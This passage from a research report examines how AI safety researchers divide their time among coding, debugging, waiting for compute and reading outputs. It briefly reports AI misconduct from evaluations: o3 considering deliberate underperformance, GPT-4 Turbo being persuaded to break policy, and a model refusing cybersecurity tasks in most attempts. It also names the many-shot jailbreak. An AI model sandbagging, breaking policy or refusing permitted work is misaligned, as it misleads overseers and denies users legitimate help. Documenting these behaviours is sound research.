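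Unlike Owen's scheme, this list separates planning an experiment from coding it. But the AI categories fit safety research badly, because an AI model is often what a safety researcher is studying. Reading a transcript in which a model lies to its user could count as analysing results, reviewing AI output or debugging AI behaviour. The second AI category also combines checking code with checking analysis, so it mixes engineering with interpretation. The list has no category for writing papers or for waiting.

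Chan and colleagues see several limits that better categories wouldn't remove. Software can't easily record someone thinking about a problem away from the office, and it can't measure how hard they are thinking at the screen. Reviewing AI's work might take less time than doing the work by hand but be more tiring. It is also hard to combine figures for people who differ in skill or work on different kinds of problem. And the split can change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a company's new priorities.

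They rate the idea as moderately feasible. Someone would still have to write the software and get it adopted, and employees may object on privacy grounds to a program that watches their screens. Detailed time breakdowns could also reveal a company's strategy. They suggest that outside organisations, such as non-profit research groups, could build the software.

### Surveys, diaries, prompts and recordings

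Screen classification is one of four main ways to find out how people spend their time, and each one misses something different.

| Method | What participants do | What it captures well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall survey | Estimate their usual shares once | Many people at low cost | Faulty memory; totals above 100% |
| Diary | Write down what they did every hour or two | Whole days, including meetings and thinking | Tedious; people who fill it in late are relying on memory again |
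| Random prompts | Say what they are doing when their phone buzzes | Average shares, including time away from the screen | Interruptions; missed prompts |
| Screen recording | Work as usual while software records | Fine detail, such as fixing code as opposed to writing it | Privacy; can't show thinking or purpose |

Screen recording has already worked with programmers. The METR team labelled 128 recordings by hand, a total of 143 hours of video, to compare how developers spend their time with and without AI (quoted in Willison, 2025). The recordings averaged 67 minutes, which is long enough to see what people do during a task, but researchers may well choose their next experiment before the recording starts.

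A recording also can't show whether the purpose of a task is engineering, because repairing a scoring program and checking a surprising result can look identical on screen. Only the researcher knows the purpose, so someone has to ask them, preferably while they are working.

Coding agents also make time harder to measure. When someone runs several at once, timing each agent's task from start to finish counts the same hour once per agent. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged METR's measurements of time per task unreliable for developers who worked this way. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that more than 10% of people who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage at least three agents at once at some point each week.

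Recording attention time and the agents' running time separately would solve this. METR took a similar approach in a small trial whose results it published in November 2026. Participants had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 active hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. The trial shows that a study can budget and count human hours even when an agent does much of the work. But because everyone had the same task, it measures speed and can't show how researchers choose to spend a normal week.

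The best main method for measuring the split is to prompt researchers at random times to name the one activity that has their attention. Because each answer names a single activity, the shares always add up to 100%. Prompts also reach people on a walk or at a whiteboard. Their weakness is that people ignore them more often during some activities, especially meetings and difficult debugging.

### A feasible study

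A useful study could be fairly small: it might recruit 100 empirical safety researchers, 25 from each of four research agendas, and follow each for ten working days. The organisers should draw names at random from the staff lists of companies, non-profits and university groups, because an open invitation would bring back the selection problem. They should also record the agenda and seniority of everyone who declines, which would show whether some kinds of researcher were missing.

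Participants would get six prompts a day at random times and answer two questions each time. The first asks what they are doing: coding, debugging, checking a run, reading outputs, planning, talking, writing, or waiting with nothing else to do. The second asks why: to build something they have already decided on, to find out what a result means, or to choose what to do next. The organisers could then count engineering both by activity and by purpose. If a prompt arrives during a meeting, the participant could answer it afterwards and mark it as late.

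At 20 seconds a prompt, this would take each person 20 minutes over the two weeks. Sixty prompts give only a rough estimate for one person. For an activity that takes half their time, the margin is about ±13 points, and somewhat more because people tend to be doing the same activity at different prompts on the same day. The average for all 100 people would be much more precise, with a margin of about ±4 points if researchers again vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. Perfect records of every minute would hardly improve that, so the organisers should spend any extra money on recruiting more people before adding more prompts.

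The study would measure differences between agendas less precisely. With 25 people in each, the margin is about ±8 points for one agenda and ±11 for the difference between two. The study could detect a gap of 20 points between interpretability and evaluation but would probably miss a gap of 5. Dividing each agenda into junior and senior researchers would leave about a dozen people in each group and a margin of about ±13, so comparing seniority within agendas would require several hundred participants.

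The organisers should spread start dates over about six months, because the split changes from week to week and, if everyone started at once, they could all be approaching the same conference deadline.

Twenty volunteers could also record their screens for one day. That would produce about 160 hours of video, not much more than the METR team labelled by hand. Two people should label some of the same footage independently to see how often they agree. The organisers could then compare the labels with the volunteers' answers to prompts, and test whether an AI classifier of the kind Chan and colleagues propose assigns the same labels. If it does, later rounds could run the classifier on participants' own computers and collect only the totals, which would remove much of the privacy problem.

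At the end of the two weeks, every participant should estimate from memory how they divided their time. Comparing those estimates with their answers to the prompts would measure recall error. If researchers overstated coding by ten percentage points, that would be a reason to lower the older estimates of coding time too, though cautiously, since people in 2022 were describing a typical week and had no coding agents to keep track of.

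The participating companies would need to agree in advance on what the organisers could publish. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other AI developers. Average hours for a few broad activities, combined across several companies, would reveal much less to competitors.

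## Why do debugging, waiting for compute and reading outputs take so long?

Debugging machine-learning code takes so long because serious mistakes often don't produce an error message. An ordinary program with a serious mistake usually stops and prints one, but a training program often runs to the end and produces a model that is a bit worse than it should be. Karpathy (2019) wrote in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* that a misconfigured network gives an error message "only if you're lucky".

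### Errors without error messages

Researchers usually monitor a training run by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. A falling loss shows that the model is learning something, but it may be learning the wrong thing. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that compares each part of a training run with a trusted reference. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, in three training frameworks and five models.

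In one case, loading OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of some of the model's weight matrices. The matrices are square, so the swap didn't change their dimensions. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but then fell, and the run passed the team's checks for stable training. Someone who knew the correct starting value would have noticed the fault in the first minute.

About half of these problems were silent, but that isn't a good estimate for safety research code, because the team mostly tested new models that few people had trained. Wen and colleagues also cite a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in deep-learning frameworks, 24.3% of which gave wrong results without crashing. Neither figure covers the scripts that researchers write for their own experiments.

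Even large teams can take a long time to notice a fault. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes one in BLOOM, a language model trained for three and a half months on 384 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Weights that should have been identical on different GPUs diverged while the loss looked normal. The BLOOM team took ten days to notice the fault and four more to find and fix the cause.

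*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) is the best record of one person's debugging hours. It describes reproducing an OpenAI and DeepMind study of training agents from human feedback. Getting the code to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing it, so debugging made up 80% of the time spent on those two stages. One silent bug, in how the code rescaled rewards and images, took up a couple of months. Rahtz was new to reinforcement learning, which is unusually sensitive to small mistakes, so 80% is probably high for other work, though it is close to the 70% that Owen's interviewee P3 estimated.

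### A bug that looks like a safety result

In this invented example, a researcher trains a chat model to refuse harmful requests and tests it on 300 of them. The original model complied with 40% and the new one complies with 6%, so the training looks like a very effective safety method.

Chat models take input in a fixed format, called the chat template, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply should begin. The researcher forgot to save the template with the new model, so the evaluation script used plain text without giving a warning. Without the markers, the model tends to continue the request as if it were a document, for example by adding more questions. The scoring program finds no harmful instructions in this text and counts it as safe.

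The researcher reads 20 of the "safe" replies and finds only two refusals. The rest ramble. There are four possible explanations: the training data taught the model to ramble, the training damaged the model, the evaluation is faulty, or the method really does make models safer by making them incoherent. The researcher then works through them:

1. To check the data, the researcher prints some training examples exactly as the training code receives them. They look fine.
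2. The loss curve is smooth, which rules out very little. But a copy of the model saved early in training, when its weights had hardly changed, rambles just as much.
3. To check the evaluation, the researcher runs the original model with the new model's settings. It rambles too, and its compliance falls to 7%. Nobody has retrained this model, so the settings must be causing the rambling.
4. The researcher prints the exact text that reaches the model, sees that the markers are missing, restores the template and repeats the test.

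| Requests the model complied with | Correct template | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 7% |
| Trained model | 37% | 6% |

The first comparison, of 40% with 6%, mixed the effect of training with the effect of the format. With the correct template, the difference is three points, with a standard error of about four points if the two sets of replies are treated as independent samples, so there is no good evidence that the method works. The fix took one line, but finding the problem could easily take three hours, and the researcher must now repeat every earlier test that used the same settings. Including fifty harmless questions in the original test would have exposed the problem sooner, because the new model would have failed to answer those too.

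Mistakes like this are common enough that a reader's comment on Hughes and Perez's workflow guide lists failing to use the official template among the mistakes to avoid. Twelve of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found involved wrongly formatted conversations or training on the wrong parts of them, and 11 of the 12 were silent. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, examines several changes to the evaluation setup, including an incorrect template, and reports that even subtle changes can noticeably alter the results.

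### Why the search is slow

Rahtz found that the best way to debug depends on how long a test takes. Trying the first idea that comes to mind is faster than thinking carefully when a test takes seconds, but it can use up a week when each test takes ten hours.

Suppose a bug has ten equally likely causes and each test has to run overnight. Testing the causes one at a time takes between five and six nights on average. Tests that each rule out about half of the remaining causes take four nights at most. Designing such a test might take an hour of thought, which is why Rahtz came to spend much more time on hypotheses and run fewer experiments.

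The other solution is to make the test smaller. Owen's interviewee P5 described starting on a single machine with a model known to work, then adding one element at a time until the fault returned. When a run on eight machines ran out of memory, Wen and colleagues reproduced the failure on one machine in about three minutes.

Automatic checks help with some bugs. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a tool that runs 18 checks on a single batch of data, typically in about a second. The tool caught 78% of the silent bugs that Gwardys planted in models new to it. But only 3 of 28 real bugs from the programming site Stack Overflow were of a kind it could detect. Many silent bugs are in the code around the model, and a person still has to look for those.

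### Twelve hours of running, six and a half of attention

The effect of waiting depends on whether one counts the researcher's working time or all elapsed time. Suppose one experiment takes 2 hours of coding, 3 of debugging, 12 of running, 1 of reading results and half an hour of choosing the next step. If the run needs no supervision, the researcher works for 6.5 of the 18.5 hours. Engineering (coding and debugging) takes 5 hours, which is 77% of working time but only 27% of elapsed time.

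| Version of the cycle | Attention time | Elapsed time | Engineering as share of attention | Engineering as share of elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no queue | 6.5 h | 18.5 h | 77% | 27% |
| Two-hour queue | 6.5 h | 20.5 h | 77% | 24% |
| Two-day queue | 6.5 h | 66.5 h | 77% | 8% |
| Four parallel runs, no queue | 9.5 h | 21.5 h | 53% | 23% |

Some of this waiting doesn't delay the research. A twelve-hour run that starts at 17:00 finishes at 5:00, four hours before anyone arrives to read the results, so making it twice as fast would not let the next experiment start sooner. Even after a two-hour queue, the run would finish before anyone arrives, but with a two-day queue the researcher has to find something else to do in the meantime.

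Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, recorded 7,399 jobs over ten days in autumn 2024 on a university cluster with 319 GPUs. The median wait was nearly two hours for single-GPU jobs and two days for multi-GPU jobs. About half of all jobs ran for less than two hours, and many of those probably waited longer than they ran. Yet the jobs used only 29% of the cluster's computing capacity, partly because each job reserved whole GPUs even if it barely used them.

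Users also had trouble guessing how long their jobs would take. Only about a fifth of time requests were within a factor of two of the actual running time. Requesting too much time lengthens the wait, and the cluster stops any job that runs past the time requested. About 34% of jobs hit their time limit, though some users had planned for this.

Chemists and chemical engineers reserved most of the GPU time on this cluster, while computer scientists reserved 4.9%. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 50 academic AI researchers, suggests that AI groups have similar problems. Respondents could typically use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more from a cloud provider. One reported waits of up to two or three days, and another said waits were "a lot longer during deadlines". A participant in the workshop behind *Envisioning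 National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) also found it hard to share compute during deadlines.

No safety group seems to have published its queue times. Groups that rent GPUs by the hour can avoid university queues, and those that study a company's model through its API may not need their own GPUs. But one reader of Hughes and Perez's guide mentioned that cheap batch requests, which an API provider processes when it has spare capacity, can take hours to return.

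Waiting also creates work. Owen's interviewee P4 kept a large spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each should run, and P1 called "babysitting training runs" very labour-intensive. A researcher who switches to another project during a run has to remember where each one stood. Rahtz kept a detailed log of ideas, current runs and results, which took significant time but was worth it because some bugs required comparing results from weeks apart. If getting back into a project takes 20 minutes and happens three times a day, it adds an hour to the 6.5 hours of attention in the example.

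### Parallel runs and smaller first tests

If four versions of an experiment use the same code and each version's results take an hour to read, the full cycle lasts 21.5 hours when the versions run in parallel and 57.5 when they run one after another. The researcher codes for just as long as for a single version, but reading results rises from 15% of attention time to 42%.

The saving is smaller if the first run's result would have changed the plan for the second, and a silent bug in the shared code will spoil all four runs. Sometimes the extra runs are necessary anyway. Rahtz repeated a successful reinforcement-learning run three times with the same settings, and only one of the three worked.

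Running a small test first also saves time. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of containing a fault that ruins a 12-hour run. The researcher needs an average of 1.67 long runs, or 20 hours, to get a valid one. If a 15-minute test catches three quarters of the faults beforehand, the average drops to 1.17 long runs, or 14 hours, plus about 25 minutes of testing. But some faults appear only at full size. Nine of Wen and colleagues' 61 problems depended on the length of the training texts, and the team first found all nine in whole training runs.

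### Reading what the model did

After the run, the researcher has to find out what the score means. Reading a transcript means following the model's reasoning and actions and checking whether the scorer judged them correctly. An interpretability researcher might collect the texts that activate part of a network most strongly, guess what they have in common and test the guess on new texts. Before interpreting a plot, researchers often have to check that the measure makes sense. A refusal score, for instance, should be close to 100% on replies that plainly refuse.

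A summary score can be badly wrong if nobody reads the outputs behind it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined an airline customer-service test that counts how often an agent completes a task in all five attempts. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often. AI models judged whether the failures were fair, and the team checked each question by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had errors or ambiguities. Without them, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

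Correct scores can also hide differences that matter for safety. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores on the airline test, but users persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break company policy about four times as often. In another case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming before it gave an honest answer. A test that checks only the answer would give o3 the same score as a model that never considered underperforming.

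Researchers can rarely read every output. At five minutes each, the more than 11,600 audits in AuditBench would take one person about 24 weeks to read full-time. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others. For agents, it suggests looking at runs with errors, runs that almost reached a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps.

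The rarer a behaviour is, the more transcripts a researcher has to read to find it. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, they must read 59 randomly chosen transcripts if the behaviour occurs in 5% of transcripts, and 299 if it occurs in 1%. At two minutes each, reading 59 transcripts takes about two hours and reading 299 takes about ten.

AI models can do much of this reading, but somebody has to tell them what to look for. Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question, reading examples to turn it into precise criteria, and then checking the AI's labels against human ones on transcripts that weren't used to write the criteria. They think log analysis is neglected partly because it takes time and money, though it is still cheaper than running more evaluations. The amount of reading is also growing. *Transect* (2026), which describes software for scanning transcripts,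 notes that agent evaluations are becoming longer, more complex and more parallel.

### How practitioners try to save time

Hughes and Perez published their workflow guide in January 2025, before coding agents could take over much of this work. Their advice comes from experience, and the guide includes no measurements of the hours saved, but it shows where two safety researchers expected to lose time.

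| Problem | What they recommend |
|---|---|
| Careful code for an idea that may fail | A quick test in a notebook, where code runs in small pieces and shows results at once |
| Losing progress when a run stops | Saving model replies and intermediate results, so that a restart continues from there |
| Runs that die when a laptop disconnects | A terminal program that keeps them going on the remote machine |
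| Unused nights | Several runs at once, or a provider's batch service, which is cheaper and handles more requests |
| Results that are hard to inspect | One file with every input and output; software for viewing logs |
| Experiments that nobody needed | Asking beforehand what result to expect and whether it would be useful |

The guide distinguishes "de-risk mode", in which researchers seek a quick answer with as little engineering as possible, from "extended project mode", in which they write tests, review code and keep the codebase well organised. Perez does about 75% of his work in de-risk mode. He used about 50 lines of code for his first test of many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

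Notebooks are quick to work in but prone to bugs, especially when people run the cells out of order. Hughes and Perez warn that in a larger project one bug can mean repeating days or weeks of work. If a review takes two hours and a bug would mean 40 hours of repeated work, the review saves time on average when it has more than a 5% chance of catching one. A review almost never saves time on a notebook experiment that takes ten minutes to repeat.

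## Why does the split differ between research agendas?

Research agendas differ in how long a run takes, how much researchers have to build before the first one, and how much output they have to read after each one. These differences affect how researchers divide their time.

Call the hours of building before the first result B. Each experiment then needs E hours of engineering and R hours of reading results and deciding what to do next. Leaving out meetings and writing, engineering's share of the researcher's time after n experiments is

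(B + nE) / (B + n(E + R)).

If n is large, B hardly matters and the share approaches E / (E + R). If n is small, B can dominate.

| Agenda | What someone must build | One run | Output | Who judges it | Where the hours should go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability on small or open models | Code that reads or changes a network's activations; prompts to test | Seconds to minutes | Plots and example texts | The researcher | Many short rounds of coding and interpretation |
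| Evaluations | Tasks, a secure environment, scoring code | Minutes to hours per attempt, often with thousands of attempts | Scores and long transcripts | Scoring code, then a person | Building at the start, reading at the end |
| Training experiments | Training data or rewards, training code, tests | Hours to weeks | A changed model, which needs an evaluation of its own | Automatic tests, then the researcher | Engineering throughout |
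| Prompting studies through a company's interface | Prompts, a script to send them, a scorer | Seconds to minutes | Mostly short replies | The researcher or another model | Reading replies and choosing the next prompts |

The last column is an inference from the others, and the running times are rough. No study seems to have timed researchers on different agendas. Researchers have documented the kind of work each agenda involves, which can support or undermine the inference but isn't enough to calculate percentages.

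### Interpretability: many short rounds

Interpretability should have a small B and a large n, at least when someone else has already trained the model. In *My Research Process* (2025), Nanda calls short feedback loops, from having an idea to seeing the result, one of interpretability's big advantages over other machine learning. Short loops matter because a project usually starts in confusion. Each result changes the next question, so the researcher can't run all the experiments at once.

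Much of the advice aims to make each round shorter. Nanda recommends using notebooks, testing code on the smallest model that will do, and keeping results in a plain table of data so that new plots take only moments to make. The engineering also changes during a project. Early on, flexible code is more useful than efficient code, but near the end it can make sense to write a library for a type of run that the project repeats many times.

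*How I Think About My Research Process* divides a project into four stages:

- **Ideation** means choosing a problem.
- **Exploration** means gathering information, often before there is any hypothesis to test.
- **Understanding** means testing specific hypotheses.
- **Distillation** means reducing the findings to a few claims, strengthening the evidence for them and writing them up.

These stages don't correspond to engineering, ideation and interpretation, because a researcher who is exploring writes code, looks at plots and thinks of questions within the same half hour. Nanda thinks most of the work in exploration is often finding the right question, and that turning it into a precise hypothesis can then be easy. Junior researchers get stuck at this stage because they believe they should already have a hypothesis and a clear next step.

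Nanda doesn't say how many hours each stage takes. The closest figure is the advice to start distillation a month before a conference deadline. In a four-month project, that would be a quarter of the elapsed time, though the month still includes some experiments.

The formula suggests a fairly even split between engineering and interpretation, but the interpretability researcher in the 2022 survey reported spending 70–75% of their time coding and debugging. They may have counted time spent studying plots as coding, or they may have had to build more from scratch than people do now. One person's estimate isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

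Some interpretability work also has long runs. One example is training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into parts that may be easier to interpret. Nanda accepts that some of this training time can't be cut. Someone who trains sparse autoencoders every week has a working pattern closer to a training researcher's.

Interpretability researchers are also changing how they judge results. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a team that moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working on tasks with testable outcomes. These tasks need data and scoring code, so the team probably spends somewhat less time arguing about what a plot means and more time building tests, though Nanda discusses research strategy rather than working hours.

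### Evaluations: expensive tasks and long transcripts

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, meaning the time a skilled person needs. It has to create the tasks and pay people to attempt them, which it calls baselining. Commenting on abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), Kwa explained that METR had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good ones are very expensive to create from scratch. Baselining had cost more than $150,000, and METR had also spent money on bounties and infrastructure. Error bars shrink roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the error bars would take about four times as many tasks.

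This preparation gets harder as models improve. David Rein of METR said on episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that longer tasks need people with more specialised skills, who cost more and fail more often. At the time, the best models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person around two hours. Rein calculated that if this length doubled every four months, it would reach 16 hours within a year. A single human attempt would then take two working days.

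A high B in money doesn't always mean a high B in researchers' hours. When METR pays an outsider to attempt a task for eight hours, those hours are part of the evaluation, but METR's research staff don't work them.

Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates models, says in *A Starter Guide For Evals* that most projects alternate between execution and conceptual work, such as deciding what property to measure and how. Because the field is young, Apollo says, many questions are conceptually straightforward and most of the project depends on execution. Apollo counts evaluating and writing up the results as execution, along with coding, so this doesn't necessarily mean a high engineering share. Apollo also thinks the most important evidence could come from a few well-designed experiments that follow weeks or months of thinking and tinkering, in which case the engineering share could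 be low.

Research agendas also differ in how much reading they require. For the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, a team ran nine models ten times on each of 71 cybersecurity exercises, producing 6,390 transcripts, many with more than 10,000 words. If every transcript had been 10,000 words long, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about two years of full-time work to read them all.

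The team read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks and noted anything odd. This reading led back to engineering, because the team then wrote code to measure how common the oddities were, using message counts, keyword searches and a language model that labelled individual messages.

One model, labelled B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It refused repeatedly, usually by typing the refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The team concluded that it couldn't tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it refused.

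Other evaluators also describe a lot of checking after automatic scoring. Rein spent a couple of weeks labelling many dozens of attempts at SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, partly to see whether its automatic tests rejected correct solutions or accepted bad ones. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), code that an agent wrote for a small set of real software tasks often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found it infeasible to search every transcript by hand for cheating, so it had language models do much of the reviewing.

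These accounts document the reading well, but the share of the week it takes depends on how often a team reuses the evaluation. For example, an evaluation might take 200 hours to build, and each model tested on it might then need 20 hours of engineering and 40 hours of reading and deciding.

| Models tested so far | Engineering hours | Total hours | Engineering share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 260 | 85% |
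| 3 | 260 | 380 | 68% |
| 10 | 400 | 800 | 50% |

Someone who joined after the evaluation was finished would spend only a third of their time on engineering. Apollo Research has advertised a job like this, for an evals engineer who runs evaluation campaigns every couple of weeks on models from the major AI companies. Two people working on evaluations could therefore report dividing their time very differently without either being unusual.

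### Training experiments: the effect of scale

Training experiments should have the highest engineering share, because the researcher has to produce a model and then evaluate it, as in AuditBench. Owen's interviewee P5 said that creating and curating datasets takes significant research effort, and described repeatedly adjusting a data mixture and evaluating the result. For a model organism, the data largely determines what flaw the model will have.

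According to Apollo's guide, fine-tuning on examples requires knowledge of GPUs, parallel jobs, batch sizes and learning rates. Reinforcement learning also needs a source of rewards, which often means building a second model to score the first one's behaviour. Apollo mentions that a well-prompted language model can do the scoring instead of a specially trained reward model.

The clearest documented contrast is between small and large experiments. In Owen's interviews, people who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while those directly involved in large ones described it as a significant challenge. P4 had to consult the scheduler's documentation to submit jobs. P5 prepared batches of experiments, launched them and made sure they didn't fail because of errors or cluster problems. P5 also said that much of this work would not appear in a typical research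 paper, so estimates of how researchers spend their time would miss it if they were based on publications.

Scale matters so much because each added machine makes a run more likely to stop, if each one independently has, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day and one failure stops the whole run.

| Run | Machine-days | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 machine for 12 hours | 0.5 | 0.05% |
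| 8 machines for 3 days | 24 | 2.4% |
| 100 machines for 2 weeks | 1,400 | 75% |

A researcher can start the first kind of run and leave it unattended. The third kind needs someone to plan for failures, save progress regularly and watch for problems, even though the machines are equally reliable in all three cases.

Only two of Owen's eight interviewees described running experiments in this detail. Extending the contrast to safety researchers is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the same hardware fails in the same ways. The contrast also suggests that most safety experiments need less of this work than training a large model from scratch. Betley's team, for instance, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so OpenAI ran the cluster.

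### Prompting studies: little to build

A researcher who sends prompts to a company's model doesn't need to train it or keep it running. Engineering can take very little time, so most of the researcher's time probably goes to reading replies and thinking of what to try next. This agenda probably has the lowest engineering share.

Apollo describes its researchers "playing with" language models. They try many prompts, stumble on something curious, form a quick hypothesis and check it with a few more examples. This teaches them how a model tends to react, but they found that knowledge hard to write down or pass on to colleagues, so a tool or a report can't easily replace the hours spent.

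Apollo distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarking. A red-teamer interacts with a model to find out whether they can get it to behave in a certain way at all. A benchmark measures how likely the behaviour is on a fixed set of inputs, and Apollo advises designing it with as little interaction with the model as possible, to avoid tailoring it to one model. So a red-teamer spends the day prompting the model, while someone building a benchmark may spend weeks on test items before running them.

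A project can begin with an afternoon of prompting and gradually come to need all the engineering that an evaluation requires. Apollo advises beginners to choose a property, play with a model until they have a crude way to measure it, turn that into a formal test, then look for the test's weaknesses and improve it.

Some evidence points against a low engineering share. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez gives a lot of weight to "getting ideas to work quickly", and he limits his weightings to "highly experimental LLM alignment research". Hughes and Perez also released two code repositories with their guide to encourage safety researchers to share more tools, and people who rarely had to write code would have little use for these. However, neither fact measures hours, and their research includes more than prompting.

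Company interfaces also make results harder to interpret, because a researcher who can't inspect the company's system has to work out from the replies whether the model, a filter or a setting caused the behaviour. This can happen even in a study with very little code. In the UK AI Security Institute's transcripts, 31% of attempts by one model contained a usage-policy warning, and two other models hardly used their reasoning mode even though the team had set reasoning to "high".

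### How shared tools move engineering out of a project

The share of time an agenda requires for engineering also depends on which tools other people have already built. In his posts, Nanda recommends TransformerLens and nnsight, two libraries that let researchers read and change a model's activations without writing the underlying code. He originally built TransformerLens because he was frustrated with the tools available.

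Suppose an interpretability project needs 80 hours of groundwork without such a library and 10 hours with it, and each experiment after that takes one hour of engineering and one of interpretation.

| Version of the project | Experiments | Engineering hours | Total hours | Engineering share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 60 | 140 | 200 | 70% |
| Library, same experiments | 60 | 70 | 130 | 54% |
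| Library, same total hours | 95 | 105 | 200 | 53% |

The library saves 70 hours of groundwork, but a researcher who still works the full 200 hours spends half of the saved time on engineering for 35 more experiments. So their engineering time falls by only a quarter, while the number of experiments rises by more than half.

In 2026 an open survey on LessWrong, a forum that many safety researchers use, asked researchers which tools they wished existed. It asked what they kept having to implement that could be a library, which features were missing from tools they already used, and which experiments they couldn't run because no suitable tool existed. The first two questions are about saving time on work that researchers already do. A tool of the third kind could increase engineering hours, because someone would have to set up the experiments it made possible. The organiser wanted newcomers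 to the field to build the requested tools, which would move engineering from experienced researchers to people who were not yet doing their own research.

Evaluation researchers have already moved some of their engineering into shared tools. The UK AI Security Institute is the main developer of Inspect, an open-source platform for running evaluations. METR has started using it, CAISI built its transcript reviewer on it, and Apollo recommends it to beginners. The Institute also worked with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing transcripts. The people who maintain these tools now do that engineering, so a survey of evaluation researchers alone would miss the time it takes.

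## How does the split change with seniority and role?

Senior researchers probably spend a smaller share of their time on engineering than junior ones, mainly because they delegate much of it. The evidence consists of a few interviews and mentors' descriptions of how they work. Nobody seems to have measured how junior and senior safety researchers on the same agenda spend their time.

### Two accounts of the same eight interviews

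Owen published two versions of the Epoch AI interviews in August 2024, and they differ on seniority. In the web version, Owen called engineering a core part of the job "in all cases", including for senior people who had taken on more planning and management. In the full report, Owen wrote "in most cases" and added that more senior participants reported spending less time on engineering as they moved towards managing other researchers.

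Most of the conflict disappears if "core" means importance rather than hours. A manager who writes no code may still spend much of the day deciding what to build or helping someone who is stuck. Interviewee P6 said that most AI jobs combine research and engineering whatever the title, and that for anyone not doing engineering, "it's almost always directly managing people who are doing the engineering".

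The remaining discrepancy is between "all" and "most". Two of the eight participants described their jobs as more management than individual contribution, and the other six were mainly individual contributors with some managerial duties. The two managers may be the exceptions behind "most", though Owen doesn't identify them as such. The full report is the better source on how participants spend their time because it mentions time directly, but it has no figures for seniority, and two managers would be too few to support any. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) describes scientists as already working this way, also without measuring it.

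### Who does what in a mentored project

Owen's participants distinguished choosing a research direction from planning particular experiments, a distinction that overlapped with the division of work between senior advisors and their juniors. Perez writes in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, his advice to collaborators, that he has usually scoped the project himself when someone is doing their first one. Because he sets the direction, he judges the junior more on execution.

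Perez's default rules for these projects include a weekly meeting and a short message after each full day of work, saying what the junior did, what comes next and what is blocking them. He may take up to a week to answer a message. He thinks a strong collaborator needs only about an hour of meetings a week, plus messages, to stay on track. If a mentor spends one hour a week with someone who works 40, the mentor supplies about 2% of the project's hours but may have decided what the project is about.

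Perez wants juniors to bring a ranked list of next steps to meetings, because the others there know less about the project and find it easier to rank options than to come up with them. He also expects the best juniors to try good ideas he hadn't thought of, since they spend more time looking at results. So juniors probably do most of the interpretation and come up with many of the day-to-day ideas, as well as doing nearly all the engineering.

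A mentor can have several such projects. In a 2025 hiring post, Google DeepMind reported that about ten members of its safety team had supervised about 50 outside researchers over the previous year, which led to about 25 papers. That is about five researchers per mentor. At an hour a week for each researcher, supervision would take about five hours of a 40-hour week, which leaves plenty of time for the mentor's own experiments.

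Influence over direction can be even more concentrated. Rohin Shah, who leads the team, guessed in the same post that his views drove roughly 50% of its prioritisation, though he called this "a completely made up number". Team members chose their own projects but had to convince him that the work could plausibly help. A few conversations could have that much influence without taking much of anyone's week.

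A third person can also take on some of the supervision. MATS, a mentorship programme for people entering AI safety research, employs research managers who guide and coordinate its researchers. If this saves the researchers some planning and coordination, engineering will take up a larger share of their remaining hours.

### One team, two ways to divide the work

In this invented example, a team of five works 200 hours a week and spends 120 of them on engineering. The team can share the engineering equally or divide it by role.

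| Member | Engineering if shared equally | Engineering if divided by role |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 24 h (60%) | 4 h (10%) |
| Senior researcher | 24 h (60%) | 20 h (50%) |
| First junior | 24 h (60%) | 32 h (80%) |
| Second junior | 24 h (60%) | 32 h (80%) |
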